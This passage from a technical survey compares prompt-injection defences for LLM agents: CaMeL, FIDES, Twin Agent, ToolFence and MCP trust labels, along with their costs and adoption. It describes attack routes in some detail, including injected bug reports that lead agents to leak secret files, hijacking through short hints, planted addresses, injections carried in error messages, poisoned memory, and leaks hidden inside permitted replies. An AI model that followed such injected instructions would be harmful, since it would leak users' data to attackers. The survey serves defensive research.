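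APPA checks a call against both the current label and the label the call would produce. The second check matters for a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. A check of only the current label would allow the call, and the label would reflect the ledger only after the tool had emailed it.

The main evaluation used Bench-Corp, 20 multi-step office tasks that test this kind of recovery. With three recent models, APPA completed 88% to 90% of runs, and none of 600 attacks succeeded. Control agents with enforcement relaxed completed 90.0% to 92.5% of runs, but 30.0% to 39.5% of attacks against them succeeded. With GPT-5.6 Luna, removing the remedies reduced completed runs from 88% to 35.0%, and removing only the child branches reduced them to 56.5%. No attacks succeeded in either case, so the recovery steps increased task completion but did not add security.

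On a second benchmark, *AgentThreatBench*, APPA allowed none of 720 attacks but completed only 64.2% to 76.7% of runs. APPA finished far more Bench-Corp tasks than two FIDES configurations, but the policies in those configurations didn't cover many of the benchmark's rules, so the comparison is weak evidence about FIDES. The paper's corresponding author works at Archestra, a vendor, so independent tests would be more convincing.

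A child branch lets an agent do more when the choices are foreseeable. It can handle the to-do list only if the parent can specify the full, fixed set of permitted tasks beforehand. Otherwise the child has to return text, which keeps its restrictive label.

### Short hints for software engineering

A programmer fixing a bug reads the report, inspects the code, runs a test and often finds that their first theory was wrong. A planner model cannot predict the test result, and no fixed set of categories can describe every bug. The bug report may also come from a stranger and contain an injection.

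*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) lets a small amount of free text through. Its Safe Agent, which acts as the planner model, can change the code and run commands but cannot see the bug report. Its Explore Agent, a quarantined model, can see the report and everything the Safe Agent has done so far, but cannot run anything. At each step, the Explore Agent may send the Safe Agent a hint of up to 100 characters, such as the name of the function where the error occurs.

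The hint can be short because the agents share most of the context. Let *T* be the trusted material, *U* the untrusted text and *I* the Safe Agent's history. The Explore Agent produces a hint *H* from all three, and the Safe Agent chooses its next action from *T*, *H* and *I*. The aim is to make that action as close as possible to the one an undefended agent would choose from *T*, *U* and *I*, while keeping *H* within the character limit.

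| Benchmark and model | Defence | Tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench with injections, GPT-5.2 | None | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Two models, no hints | 0% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |

The first benchmark consists of 232 real bugs from open-source projects, with attacks added to the bug reports. The agent without hints failed every time, since it had to fix a bug that nobody had described to it. Twin Agent cost about twice as much per bug as the undefended agent. Hu and colleagues did not run CaMeL on these tasks. On AgentDojo, they allowed CaMeL three attempts at a working program instead of ten, which lowered its score by a few points, and gave Twin Agent 200 characters per hint.

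This design gives up control-flow integrity. The planner model reads hints, which are untrusted text of the kind that Willison's controller must never pass on. The design's security depends on the assumption that few injections are both short enough to fit in a hint and strong enough to take over a leading model. A detector also screens each hint, and the Safe Agent receives a reminder not to treat hints as commands.

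Hu and colleagues tested this with an attack tailored to the design. They used an automated search to generate persuasive hints, and an injection in the bug report instructed the Explore Agent to copy them out. In single-step tests, the Explore Agent always copied the hints, but the Safe Agent never followed them. Over complete tasks, the Safe Agent carried out the attacker's action in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%). When the team reran those 11 cases five times each, none of the attacks succeeded, so the failures seem to be partly due to chance. An attacker who can file many bug reports would still have many chances to succeed.

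The limit also applies to each hint rather than to the whole task, so a long task gives an attacker many chances. In smaller tests, raising the limit towards 200 characters improved the agent's results and the attacker's. Both attack goals, deleting a file and writing a secret code to a new one, were unrelated to the bug. A hint that pointed the Safe Agent towards a plausible but insecure repair would be harder to recognise, and the team did not test one. The design also does not protect against instructions planted in the code itself, because the Safe Agent reads the repository and its command output directly.

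## Why do these defences fit badly into existing agent frameworks?

An agent framework is a library that supplies the ordinary agent loop, so a developer writes only the tools and the instructions. That loop puts every tool result into the model's context, but a dual-model defence has to keep most results away from the planner model. A developer therefore has to change the loop itself and cannot just add the defence as another tool.

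| | Ordinary framework | What an interpreter needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tool results | Go into the model's conversation | Stay in variables outside the planner model's context |
| Form of a result | Often free text | A declared type, with named fields |
| Origin of a result | Usually unrecorded | A label on every value |
| Tool calls | Come from the loop, scripts and other tools | Come only from the interpreter |
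| Memory | Plain text | Text stored with its labels |

Tools from other companies make these needs harder to meet. Agents often reach these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A company runs a server that lists its tools. The agent's software, called the client, passes the list to the model, makes the calls the model requests and receives the results.

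An interpreter could act as the client in the Model Context Protocol, because the protocol's current tool specification, *Tools* (2026), lets developers choose how a model and a user interact with the tools. But the server's owner writes the tool descriptions, which CaMeL's planner model reads as trusted text. The owner can also add tools later, and these have no policy when they are added.

### Results without a declared form

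A CaMeL program can use part of a result, such as the start time of a meeting, only if the planner model knows which field will hold it. If a tool returns a paragraph, the program has to query the quarantined model for each value. Similarly, FIDES can show the planner model the time of an email and hide the subject only if the two arrive as separate fields.

MCP lets a server declare the form of its results in an output schema, but this is optional. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,856 tools from 100 open-source servers chosen largely by popularity. All the tools described their inputs, but only 234 (12.6%) had an output schema.

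A result that matches its schema can still be unsafe for the planner model to read. In the specification's weather example, the temperature is a number, but the description of the conditions is a string, which could contain an instruction. The specification recommends that tools also return structured results as plain text for older clients, so an interpreter has to keep that copy away from the planner model too.

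The latest revision of the Model Context Protocol, from July 2026, gave developers more freedom in writing schemas. According to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a structured result may now be any JSON value, including a single string. A server can therefore declare a schema that gives an interpreter almost no information about the result.

Error messages are another source of conflict. The specification recommends that clients give the model any error a tool reports, so that the model can correct its call, but CaMeL censors errors before they reach its planner model. A client that followed the recommendation literally would let an outside server send text to the planner model.

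### What MCP records about trust

The specification has no standard field for who wrote a piece of data or who may read it. A server can attach notes to a result, but they cover only its intended audience, its priority and when it last changed. A mail server therefore has no standard way to mark a subject line as written by a stranger.

Servers can attach four hints to each tool, which indicate whether it:

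- only reads data;
- may destroy something;
- is safe to call twice with the same arguments;
- deals with an open world of outside parties.

The open-world hint is the closest thing to a label, because a client can treat whatever a tool with that hint returns as untrusted. But the hint applies to the whole tool, so the client would treat every email in a mailbox the same way.

If a server provides no hints about a tool, a client should assume that the tool may change or destroy data and that it reaches outside parties. This default is safe, but an assistant that followed it would ask for approval even before using a harmless tool such as a unit converter.

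Many tools have no hints. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools on 195 randomly chosen servers and found no hints on 58.8% of the tools. Each server annotated either all of its tools or none. In the sample of popular servers, 82.5% of tools had no annotations.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports a census of 98,291 tools on remote servers, of which 65.8% stated whether they were destructive. The share falls to about 38% without one publisher, which supplied 45% of the tools and filled in all four hints on every one.

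A server can also give false hints. In a post on these annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that a server could declare a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. Clients must therefore ignore or distrust hints from untrusted servers, and the post recommends network controls or sandboxes where a guarantee is needed. Trust labels from a server would have the same weakness.

#### Proposals for trust labels

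The March 2026 post lists five open proposals for new annotations. One, written by people at GitHub and OpenAI, concerns trust and sensitivity. A new interest group, with members from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Anthropic, planned to discuss whether annotations should also apply to individual tool results. Labels would require annotations at that level.

The group can only make recommendations, and its Model Context Protocol charter page does not make the trust proposal part of the standard. The July revision added no trust labels, and the protocol's index of final and accepted proposals, which has entries as late as October 2026, doesn't include the proposal.

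Developers can already put labels in MCP's general metadata field, `_meta`, under a name of their own. A client not written to handle that name will ignore the label. Custom labels therefore work when one organisation controls both the client and the server, but they do not give MCP clients a common way to enforce labels.

### Memory and streaming

Users often refer back to earlier results. Suppose a user asks for a summary of Bob's email and then writes, "Do the second thing he suggests." An ordinary agent still has the email in its conversation, but a planner model has only a variable name for it. If Bob's suggestion could be anything, the planner cannot plan the task in advance.

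FIDES lets the planner model read an email, but the conversation then takes on the email's label. Many agents shorten long conversations by replacing older messages with a summary. The summary needs the combined label of everything it replaces, even if the summary omits the untrusted text.

An agent that saves notes for later sessions has to save their labels too. Otherwise, an injection that entered as untrusted text could return in a later session as the agent's own trusted note. An August 2026 article in SC Media, by an author at the security company Sophos, compares a poisoned memory to a backdoor that opens in every session.

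Streaming creates a smaller difficulty. Chat programs usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. If the answer contains a variable, the software has to wait for the variable's full name before filling in the content. It also has to hold back a web address until it can check all of it, because loading an image from it could leak data.

MCP servers can send progress reports and log messages before a call finishes. An interpreter that hides only the final result would leave these visible, so it needs to treat them as tool output too.

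### Calls outside the interpreter

An interpreter can enforce a policy only on calls that pass through it. If a tool makes further calls internally, the interpreter has access only to the tool's input and output. For example, a document tool might fetch a web page, combine it with a private file, and return both as a single string. Someone then has to label that string without seeing how the tool produced it.

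#### Labels lost between calls

*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) tested a runtime that checks permissions before each call to an MCP-style tool. The runtime keeps data in labelled containers and checks the label when one tool passes a container to another. But if the agent reads the text in a container and then types it into an ordinary argument, the label is lost, so an authorised call to an authorised recipient can carry a secret.

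Liu closed this route by making sensitive reads return a reference that the agent could pass on but not read, much like the variables in Willison's design. This blocked every tested leak through those references without stopping unrelated work. The defence does not help if the agent has already learned the secret in some other way. It also requires the agent to work without reading the text behind the reference, which ordinary frameworks are not designed for.

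Tools that hide their internal workings make continuous label tracking impractical, so *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a system that compares each argument with values the agent has already handled and links any match to the value's source. The system can recognise some simple re-encodings of a secret, but not a paraphrase, a translation or a secret split into pieces.

PACE leaves the agent's loop largely intact. Across eight benchmarks and three model families, it lowered the task completion rate by at most three percentage points, and it had the lowest attack success rate in most comparisons. However, those experiments used a version that can restore some blocked calls, so part of the formal guarantee no longer holds.

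#### Agents that already write code

Some agents write a script that calls several tools, which resembles CaMeL. The model's ability to write code helps, but running the existing scripts in a safer interpreter would not be enough, and two other things would have to change.

CaMeL fits badly into existing agent frameworks partly because its planner model has to finish its program before any tool runs. A coding agent often runs one script, reads the output and then writes another, so injected text in the output can influence the next script.

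Adopting CaMeL also means changing the language the agent writes code in. An ordinary Python script or shell command can read files, start other programs and connect to the internet without making a separate tool call, and ordinary Python does not attach CaMeL's labels to values. CaMeL's restricted language prevents code from bypassing tool calls, but it also removes many of the libraries and commands that make coding agents useful.

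The MCP post on annotations describes how researchers combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code on the user's computer. The calendar event contained the injection, and the code tool provided a way to steal data. According to the post, a single injected instruction could cause such a theft at any time if an agent has unrestricted shell access.

A framework could treat each shell command as a single tool call and check it before it runs, but this leaves what happens inside the command unobserved. A command that reads a private file and uploads it has already leaked the file by the time the framework labels its output. Sandboxes can limit the damage by restricting access to files and network connections, but they do not track where values came from.

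### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

FIDES is easier to add to a framework than CaMeL because its planner model already works in an ordinary loop. Microsoft released a version in May 2026 as part of Agent Framework, its library for building agents. This version is middleware, software that runs before and after each tool call. Microsoft's announcement, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), describes the feature as experimental, and developers have to switch it on.

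#### What the developer writes

A developer has to label the sources of data and set limits on the tools that use it. In this made-up example, the property names are Microsoft's:

```python
@tool(additional_properties={"source_integrity": "untrusted"})
async def read_notes(meeting: str) -> str: ...

@tool(additional_properties={"accepts_untrusted": False})
async def change_password(new: str) -> dict: ...

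@tool(additional_properties={"max_allowed_confidentiality": "public"})
async def post_publicly(text: str) -> dict: ...
```

The first tool's results are always untrusted. The second tool does not run on untrusted data, and the third publishes only public data. A tool can also label each item it returns, so a mailbox tool could label a colleague's email differently from a stranger's.

The middleware combines these labels automatically, but it cannot check whether the developer labelled a source correctly. If a developer marks a folder of customer complaints as trusted, the middleware will let an injection in one of the complaints influence a password change.

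Microsoft's documents are inconsistent about what happens when a developer forgets to label a tool. The announcement describes an unlabelled tool's output as trusted and public. The reference documentation gives the default as untrusted and public, but elsewhere on the same page it describes the output as inheriting the labels of the tool's inputs. Under the inheritance rule, a web search for a phrase the user typed could return pages labelled "trusted". A developer who relies on the default therefore needs to test what the installed version does.

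If a developer forgets to label a private database, both defaults treat its contents as public, so the limit on the publishing tool will not stop a leak.

#### When untrusted content arrives

By default, the middleware hides untrusted results behind variable names, as the original FIDES does. To process a hidden result, the planner model sends the quarantined model a question and the variable's name, for example to get a two-sentence summary of a bug report. The framework stores the answer as another untrusted variable.

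The developer has to supply a second, quarantined model for this. Without one, the function returns only placeholder text, so hiding the results would leave the agent unable to process them. Each query is also a single question and answer, so the quarantined model cannot search for missing information or continue over several turns.

The planner model can also still inspect a variable directly, and the framework records this in a log.

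Developers can also turn off the hiding and keep the policy checks, as Microsoft does in its main example. In that example, an agent that sorts GitHub bug reports reads a malicious report, follows an instruction in it and opens a file of secrets. The framework allows this step but labels the conversation private. When the agent tries to post the file's contents in a public comment, the middleware refuses the call or requests the user's approval.

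The comment tool's limit protects only confidentiality, so on its own it would not prevent an attacker from dictating a misleading comment that contains no private data. To prevent that, the developer would also need to stop the tool from accepting untrusted data, but the agent would then need approval to comment on a public report it had read.

#### What it lacks compared with CaMeL

| | CaMeL | FIDES in Agent Framework |
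|---|---|---|
| Plan | A complete program before any tool runs | One call at a time |
| Who may see data | A list of permitted readers | Three levels: public, private and user identity |
| Policies | A function that can inspect every argument | Fixed limits on the labels that a tool accepts |
| Quarantined model's answer | Must match a declared type | Text |

The three levels cannot express the rule that protects Bob's document. If the document is private and the email tool accepts only public data, the middleware blocks sending it even to Bob's real address. If the tool accepts private data, its confidentiality limit also allows sending the document to the attacker's address. The developer could also make the tool refuse untrusted data, but Bob's address comes from the meeting notes, so the user would again have to approve it.

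As in the original FIDES, reading one untrusted bug report makes the rest of the run untrusted, unless the developer removes the text. Microsoft is considering ways to limit this to particular messages. It also acknowledges that the approval requests are crude, since they show the tool and the label that caused the refusal but not the full history of the data.

Developers using Microsoft's framework can start by running an existing agent with labels but no enforcement, then checking the log for calls that the policies would have blocked. This shows how much legitimate work the policies would interrupt before anyone depends on them. It works only in Python so far. A version for .NET, the framework's other main platform, is listed in the reference documentation as "coming soon".

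### Prototypes for MCP and Copilot

Microsoft's later post, *Information-flow control*, describes how to send labels between MCP servers and clients in the `_meta` field. These labels are more precise than the three levels in Agent Framework because they can name individual readers, and different parts of a result can have different labels.

One example policy controls messages to a Microsoft Teams channel. It allows a message if the agent chose to send it in a trusted conversation. Otherwise, it looks up the channel's members and checks whether each may read the content. If a member may not, it names that person and asks the user. A similar email policy could express the rule that protects Bob's document.

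Developers have to do more work for each tool. Microsoft built a gateway program between the client and servers that do not label their own results. To add a server, a developer has to describe the form of each tool's results, write a function that labels them, and write or choose a policy.

The existing MCP hints can greatly reduce that programming work. Microsoft suggests allowing any read-only tool that stays within a closed system, and allowing an open-world read only if its arguments are public. A destructive tool would always need the user's approval. Results from open-world tools would be treated as untrusted, and results from tools that require a login would be treated as private. However, most tools in the random sample lack these hints.

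GitHub has added optional labels to its MCP server. They mark material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private repositories as private and trusted. A stranger's email would therefore be marked as trusted if an employee pasted it into a private bug report. pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the documentation for GitHub's labelling code, states that the code only defines the labels and that a separate service enforces them.

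Microsoft and GitHub also built a prototype for Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. It keeps one label for the whole conversation, updates it after every tool result and checks it before certain calls. Users have to enable the prototype with the `FIDES_IFC` setting. It covers only some tools on GitHub's MCP server and none from other MCP servers. Microsoft doesn't mention a quarantined model, so the prototype uses information-flow control without the dual-model design.

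### How far adoption has gone

The SC Media article claims that no mainstream agent had adopted CaMeL or the dual-LLM pattern. It names Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. At first sight, Microsoft's releases contradict this, but they concern different products and different stages of use:

| Product | What it has | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Framework | Labels, policies and an optional quarantined model | Released as an experimental feature |
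| Copilot CLI | One conversation label and some policies | Prototype, off by default |
| GitHub's MCP server | Labels on results | Optional, with enforcement elsewhere |

The article lists finished agents, whereas Agent Framework is a library for developers. Its FIDES feature offers the dual-model pattern, so the pattern has moved beyond research code. The Copilot prototype is closer to a counterexample, but it is partial, and its protection is off by default.

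The article also makes a broad claim based on one security professional's view, not on a survey of each company's code. Microsoft reports that GitHub's agentic workflows, which run agents on software repositories, use similar labels to enforce information-flow control. Whether this counts as adoption depends on whether the term covers any use of labels or requires a separate model for untrusted text.

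Demand from developers is uneven too. According to the MCP post on annotations, people who build autonomous agents tend to see confirmation requests as an obstacle and prefer sandboxes, while large companies want more detailed hints about their tools. As of March 2026, no MCP client showed those hints in its approval requests.

Large companies may therefore be the first to use these defences widely. A company that runs its own agents and tool servers can agree on labels internally and put them in `_meta` without waiting for the standard to change, whereas a person who connects a personal assistant to a dozen outside services cannot get those services to adopt the same labels.

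## How much do the extra model calls cost?

CaMeL uses two models but can make fewer calls than an ordinary agent, because its planner model does not run again after every tool result. It is still several times slower in published measurements, and in most of them it also uses more tokens.

### Counting the calls

An ordinary agent that makes *n* tool calls one after another needs *n* + 1 model calls, one to request each tool and one to write the answer. Published figures fit this count. *AgentDyn* reports an average of 3.49 steps per AgentDojo task, and *AgentSentry* (2026) measured an average of 4.49 model calls for an undefended agent on AgentDojo's 97 tasks.

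CaMeL needs one call to write the program, *r* calls to repair it and *m* calls to the quarantined model. FIDES keeps the ordinary loop, so each query to the quarantined model takes two calls, one for the planner model to write the query and one for the quarantined model to process it.

The table applies these counts to a task with four tool calls and two questions for the quarantined model. The numbers are calculated from the designs, not measured.

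| Agent | Model calls | With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | *n* + 1 | 5 |
| CaMeL, no repairs | 1 + *m* | 3 |
| CaMeL, three repairs | 1 + *r* + *m* | 6 |
| FIDES | *n* + 2*m* + 1 | 9 |

CaMeL therefore makes fewer calls whenever *r* + *m* is less than *n*. It loses this advantage if a program queries the quarantined model once for each of 20 emails that an ordinary agent could read in a single call. An ordinary agent can also reduce its model calls by requesting several tools at once.

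Doubling is a better estimate for FIDES and for some defences that have no quarantined model. *AgentSentry*'s defence replays parts of a run to find out whether a tool result caused the agent's next action. On tasks without an attack, this raised the average number of model calls from 4.49 to 8.04 and multiplied token use by 2.51 and running time by 2.22.

### Why tokens and time do not follow the call count

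An ordinary agent sends its whole conversation to the model at every step. If the first of four tool calls returns a long email, the model processes that email four times before the task ends. In CaMeL, only the quarantined model processes the email, once for each question about it. CaMeL can therefore use fewer tokens on tasks with long tool results.

But the planning call is larger than an ordinary call, because its prompt has to explain the restricted form of Python and describe what each tool returns. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that AgentDojo's tool descriptions didn't give the format of the results, so they added it to every description because CaMeL's planner model needs it in advance. They regard this as a modest, one-time job, but the longer descriptions add tokens to every planning call and every repair.

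The planner model also has to write a whole program, whereas a tool request may take one line. Models write one token at a time, so long outputs make the user wait, and they also cost more. *Can a Frontier LLM Repair a Quantized Network by Tool-Free Weight-Space Programming?* (2026), a paper on an unrelated subject, lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

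Two defences can also take about the same time but use very different numbers of tokens. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both time and tokens for several defences in *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*. Task Shield, which uses models to check every tool call and result, averaged 17.23 seconds and about 501,000 tokens per AgentDojo task. CaMeL took almost the same time, 17.30 seconds, but used 5,083 tokens.

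### What the measurements show

Four papers provide most of the comparisons between CaMeL and an undefended agent. Ji and colleagues compared existing defences, while the other three papers each propose a new one:

- *Indirect Prompt Injections* tests a firewall, in which a model rewrites each tool result to remove suspected instructions.
- Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, check each tool call against permissions derived from the user's request.
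- He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, rerun each step with the commands in tool results toned down, and block calls that the agent no longer makes.

All four used AgentDojo. The ratio in the last column is CaMeL's figure divided by the undefended agent's.

| Source and model | Runs | What was counted | No defence | CaMeL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, GPT-4o (November 2024) | 97 tasks, no attack | Seconds | 4.98 | 17.30 | 3.5 |
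| | | All tokens | 8,020 | 5,083 | 0.6 |
| *Indirect Prompt Injections*, GPT-4o (August 2024) | AgentDojo tasks | Input tokens, median | 2,004 | 3,643 | 1.8 |
| | | Output tokens, median | 271 | 585 | 2.2 |
| | | Input tokens, mean | 3,764 | 13,463 | 3.6 |
| | | Output tokens, mean | 303 | 1,843 | 6.1 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-max | 200 runs | Seconds | 6.31 | 81.7 | 12.9 |
| He and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 882 attacked runs | Seconds | 11.48 | 165.47 | 14.4 |
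| | | Input tokens | 11,924 | 126,572 | 10.6 |
| | | Output tokens | 811 | 22,727 | 28.0 |
| He and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | 882 attacked runs | Seconds | 14.23 | 105.44 | 7.4 |
| | | Input tokens | 22,770 | 89,720 | 3.9 |
| | | Output tokens | 467 | 3,242 | 6.9 |

The text of *Indirect Prompt Injections* gives different ratios for CaMeL on the median task, 2.82 for input and 2.73 for output. These are probably mistakes, because they don't match the medians in the same paper, while the ratios it gives for its own firewall do.

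The means matter more than the medians for the total bill. CaMeL's mean input is almost four times its median, which suggests that a minority of very expensive tasks account for much of the total.

None of these figures account for unfinished tasks. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, CaMeL completed 59.8% of tasks and the undefended agent 80.4%. Dividing the average time per task by these shares gives about 29 seconds per completed task for CaMeL and 6 seconds for the undefended agent.

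### Why the results disagree

#### Repairs

CaMeL's running time varies widely by type of task. With GPT-4o, Ji and colleagues recorded averages of 10.5 to 12 seconds in three of AgentDojo's suites but 41.8 seconds in Travel, where CaMeL completed only a quarter of the tasks.

Repairs are a likely reason. In one run, a program failed to convert a restaurant's rating into a number because the text also contained reviews, so the planner model had to write another program. The error message included an injection from the reviews, and the new program made the hotel booking that the attacker wanted. Besides adding to the cost, a repair can therefore weaken security if CaMeL fails to censor untrusted text in the error message.

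The tests on small models showed that weaker planners need more repairs, but token use also depends on a model's writing style. CaMeL used seven times as many output tokens with Gemini 2.5 Flash as with Llama 3.3 70B. For IPIGuard, which also plans in advance, the ratio was eight. Without a defence, it was less than two. Gemini may write long reasoning before it produces a plan.

#### What each paper counts

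*Indirect Prompt Injections* does not count the tokens in tool documentation, because OpenAI's interface does not show how it counts them. This omission probably favours the ordinary agent, which sends the documentation at every step, whereas CaMeL sends it only when it writes or repairs its plan.

Even so, the two GPT-4o studies are hard to reconcile, with CaMeL averaging about 15,300 tokens per task in one and 5,083 in the other. The larger figure omits tool documentation, so including it would only widen the gap. Ji and colleagues switched off the parts of CaMeL that need manual configuration, which may have avoided some repairs. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of what a new deployment would cost.

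Li et al. and He et al. include every model call when they measure time, but count tokens only for the agent doing the user's task. This understates the token use of defences with helper models. For *AttriGuard*, the count shows a 7% increase in Gemini's input tokens but leaves out the tokens used by GPT-4.1-mini, which rewrites the tool results and judges some of the calls.

#### Attacks during the test

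An undefended agent may use tokens on the attacker's task as well as the user's. In tests by He and colleagues, undefended Gemini carried out the attacker's task in 33% of runs, which raised the baseline token count and made every defence's token use look lower by comparison.

Attacks can slow CaMeL down too. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that its average time on the Banking and Slack suites was 32.8 seconds without an attack and 65.0 seconds with one. A ratio from attacked runs is therefore a poor estimate of the overhead in ordinary work, and could be too high or too low.

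#### Speed and the choice of comparison

The time per task can also differ between papers that use the same model. Undefended agents using Qwen3-Max averaged 17.09 seconds per task in *AgentSentry* and 6.31 seconds in the subset that Li and colleagues timed. Ratios within one paper are therefore more informative than comparisons of seconds across papers.

Most of the evidence comes from people promoting a cheaper alternative. Ji and colleagues, who were not promoting one, found the smallest slowdown, but their tests also used a different model and included no attacks.

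The cheaper defences do not offer CaMeL's guarantee. The attack success rate against the firewall reached about 30% on the Slack suite when attacks grew more sophisticated after each failure. Attacks tuned against *AttriGuard* succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama. Neither paper tested CaMeL against the same attacks, so these results do not show how much more security CaMeL provides for its higher cost.

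### Ways to cut the bill

#### A smaller quarantined model

*Can a Frontier LLM Repair a Quantized Network by Tool-Free Weight-Space Programming?* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs an eighth as much, at the rate listed for contexts above 100,000 tokens. Using Haiku instead of Opus as the quarantined model would make each question much cheaper.

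The total saving is smaller because the planner model generates most of the output. In the desktop tests in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, the planner generated about three times as many output tokens as all the quarantined calls combined. At that ratio, replacing Opus with Haiku in the quarantined role would cut output costs by about 22%.

Using a weaker model does not reduce control-flow integrity, but the model may return more wrong values, including ones an attacker planted, and only the policies can then stop them.

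The choice of reading model matters more for a firewall, because that model is the defence. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, 0.02% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded when GPT-4o was the firewall. With Llama 3.3 70B, 0.68% succeeded, and the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 69.2% to 62.2%.

#### Caching prompts and plans

Providers can store the opening part of a prompt and charge less when a later call repeats it. In the Claude price list, storing text costs 125% of the normal input price, and reading it back costs 5%. CaMeL can reuse its long planning instructions this way without changing what either model sees, so its security stays the same.

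An ordinary agent benefits too, because each call repeats most of the previous one. A rough calculation uses the mean token counts from *Indirect Prompt Injections* and the prices for Sonnet 5.5:

| Input tokens | No defence | CaMeL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at full price | 1.1 cents per task | 4.5 cents per task | 4.3 |
| All read from the cache | 0.3 cents per task | 2.0 cents per task | 5.8 |

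Real bills would fall between these extremes, and Sonnet would not write exactly as much as GPT-4o. Caching makes both agents cheaper but increases CaMeL's relative cost, because it does not reduce the price of output.

A system could also save the whole program for a request that users repeat, such as a daily summary of unread email. The four-tool task would then need only the two quarantined calls. A saved program is as safe as a new one if the planner model wrote it from trusted text alone and the interpreter still checks every call. However, the system might run a saved program for a request that only looks similar. It might also save a program that an injection influenced during a repair, and one successful attack would then affect every later user.

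Li and colleagues tested a narrower kind of reuse. *ToolFence* saves the form of an approved permission, such as a payment whose recipient and amount must both come from the user's request. It does not save the account number or the amount, so software still checks those against each new request. Reusing permissions this way halved how often a model had to review a call, with no change in attack success.

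#### Calling a model only when no rule applies

*ToolFence* also avoids model calls by trying fixed rules first. Before the task starts, a model given only the user's request and trusted tool descriptions lists the permitted calls and where each important argument must come from. Ordinary software approves any call that matches. If the agent needs a tool not on the list, a separate model reviews the proposal and can grant a new permission.

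The team removed parts of the system one at a time on Agent Security Bench, a benchmark whose attacks include planted memories. The agent used Llama 3.3 70B:

| Version | Utility under attack | Attack success rate | Model reviews per task | Time compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 40.1% | 45.4% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Model reviews every call | 42.0% | 7.0% | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Full *ToolFence* | 44.3% | 5.1% | 0.9 | 1.8 |
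| Without saved permissions | 44.3% | 5.1% | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Without argument checks | 45.0% | 24.0% | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Without model reviews | 35.8% | 4.8% | 0 | 1.5 |

Using rules first took half as long as reviewing every call, and slightly fewer attacks succeeded. The argument checks provided much of the security and added almost no time. The model reviews mainly helped the agent finish tasks that the first list of permissions did not cover.

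Attackers can also try to persuade the model that does those reviews. On AgentLAB, a benchmark of attacks spread over many steps, 29.4% of attacks succeeded against *ToolFence* with Qwen3-max. Some attackers split their instructions across several records so that a harmful action looked necessary for the task, and the reviewing model approved it.

The rules are also more permissive than CaMeL's in that they can allow an argument from a source the user named, as long as the value appears there. If that source is the meeting notes, an attacker's address planted in them could pass as Bob's. A CaMeL policy that requires a trusted recipient would block it.

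Hand-written policies can replace the model reviews. When Ji and colleagues ran Progent with hand-written policies, it averaged 3.95 seconds per AgentDojo task, allowed no attacks and completed 72.2% of tasks. When a model wrote the policies during the run, Progent averaged 16.35 seconds, allowed 2.7% of attacks and completed 77.3% of tasks. The hand-written policies drew on considerable knowledge of the benchmark, so a company would have to do similar work for its own tools to get the same speed.

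## Can the quarantined model's structured output be exploited?

Requiring structured output restricts the form of the quarantined model's answer but does not make the answer true. If the answer must be a whole number, software can reject a sentence or an empty reply, but it cannot detect from the form alone that the model has read an invoice for 90 as one for 900. An injection in the invoice can therefore produce a false answer that passes every type check.

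The effect of a false answer depends on how the plan uses it:

| Use of the answer | Example | Effect of a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Argument to a tool | An account number goes to the payment tool | The planned action uses the wrong value |
| Condition | A yes or no decides whether to pay | The program takes the wrong branch |
| Content to send out | A drafted reply goes to a stranger | Private data leaves in a permitted message |

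The attack on Bob's address is a case of a wrong argument. All three effects are compatible with control-flow integrity.

### Private data in a permitted reply

Dongol models the leak of private data with a small agent that follows Willison's pattern and has no labels. Its plan has four steps:

1. Read Alice's private notes.
2. Read an email from an outsider.
3. Give both to the quarantined model and ask for a reply.
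4. Send the reply to the outsider.

An uncorrupted model would base the reply on the email alone. An injection in the email can make the model quote the notes, and step 4 then sends them to the attacker.

Without an injection, Alice's notes don't affect the agent's reply to an email, so the reply reveals nothing about them. With the injection, the same email gets different replies depending on what the notes contain. Dongol counts this as a leak because no email could make an uncorrupted agent reveal the same difference between sets of notes.

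A stricter form would reduce this leak but not stop it. If the reply had to be yes or no, an injection could still make the answer "yes" whenever the notes mention a particular client, so each email would reveal one fact.

Labels close the leak because the interpreter labels the reply private when the notes have gone into the query, and a policy can then refuse to send it. In Dongol's version with labels, this policy also blocks every honest reply, because honest replies have the same label. The protection fails if the attacker can see the contents of refused messages, for example in a public log. Seeing only which tool the policy refused reveals nothing about the notes.

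A simpler remedy in this example is to leave the notes out of the query. The legitimate reply does not use them, and the quarantined model cannot copy text it never received. This does not work for an assistant that needs private data to answer, such as one that tells outsiders when the user is free.

### Passing only numbers and fixed choices

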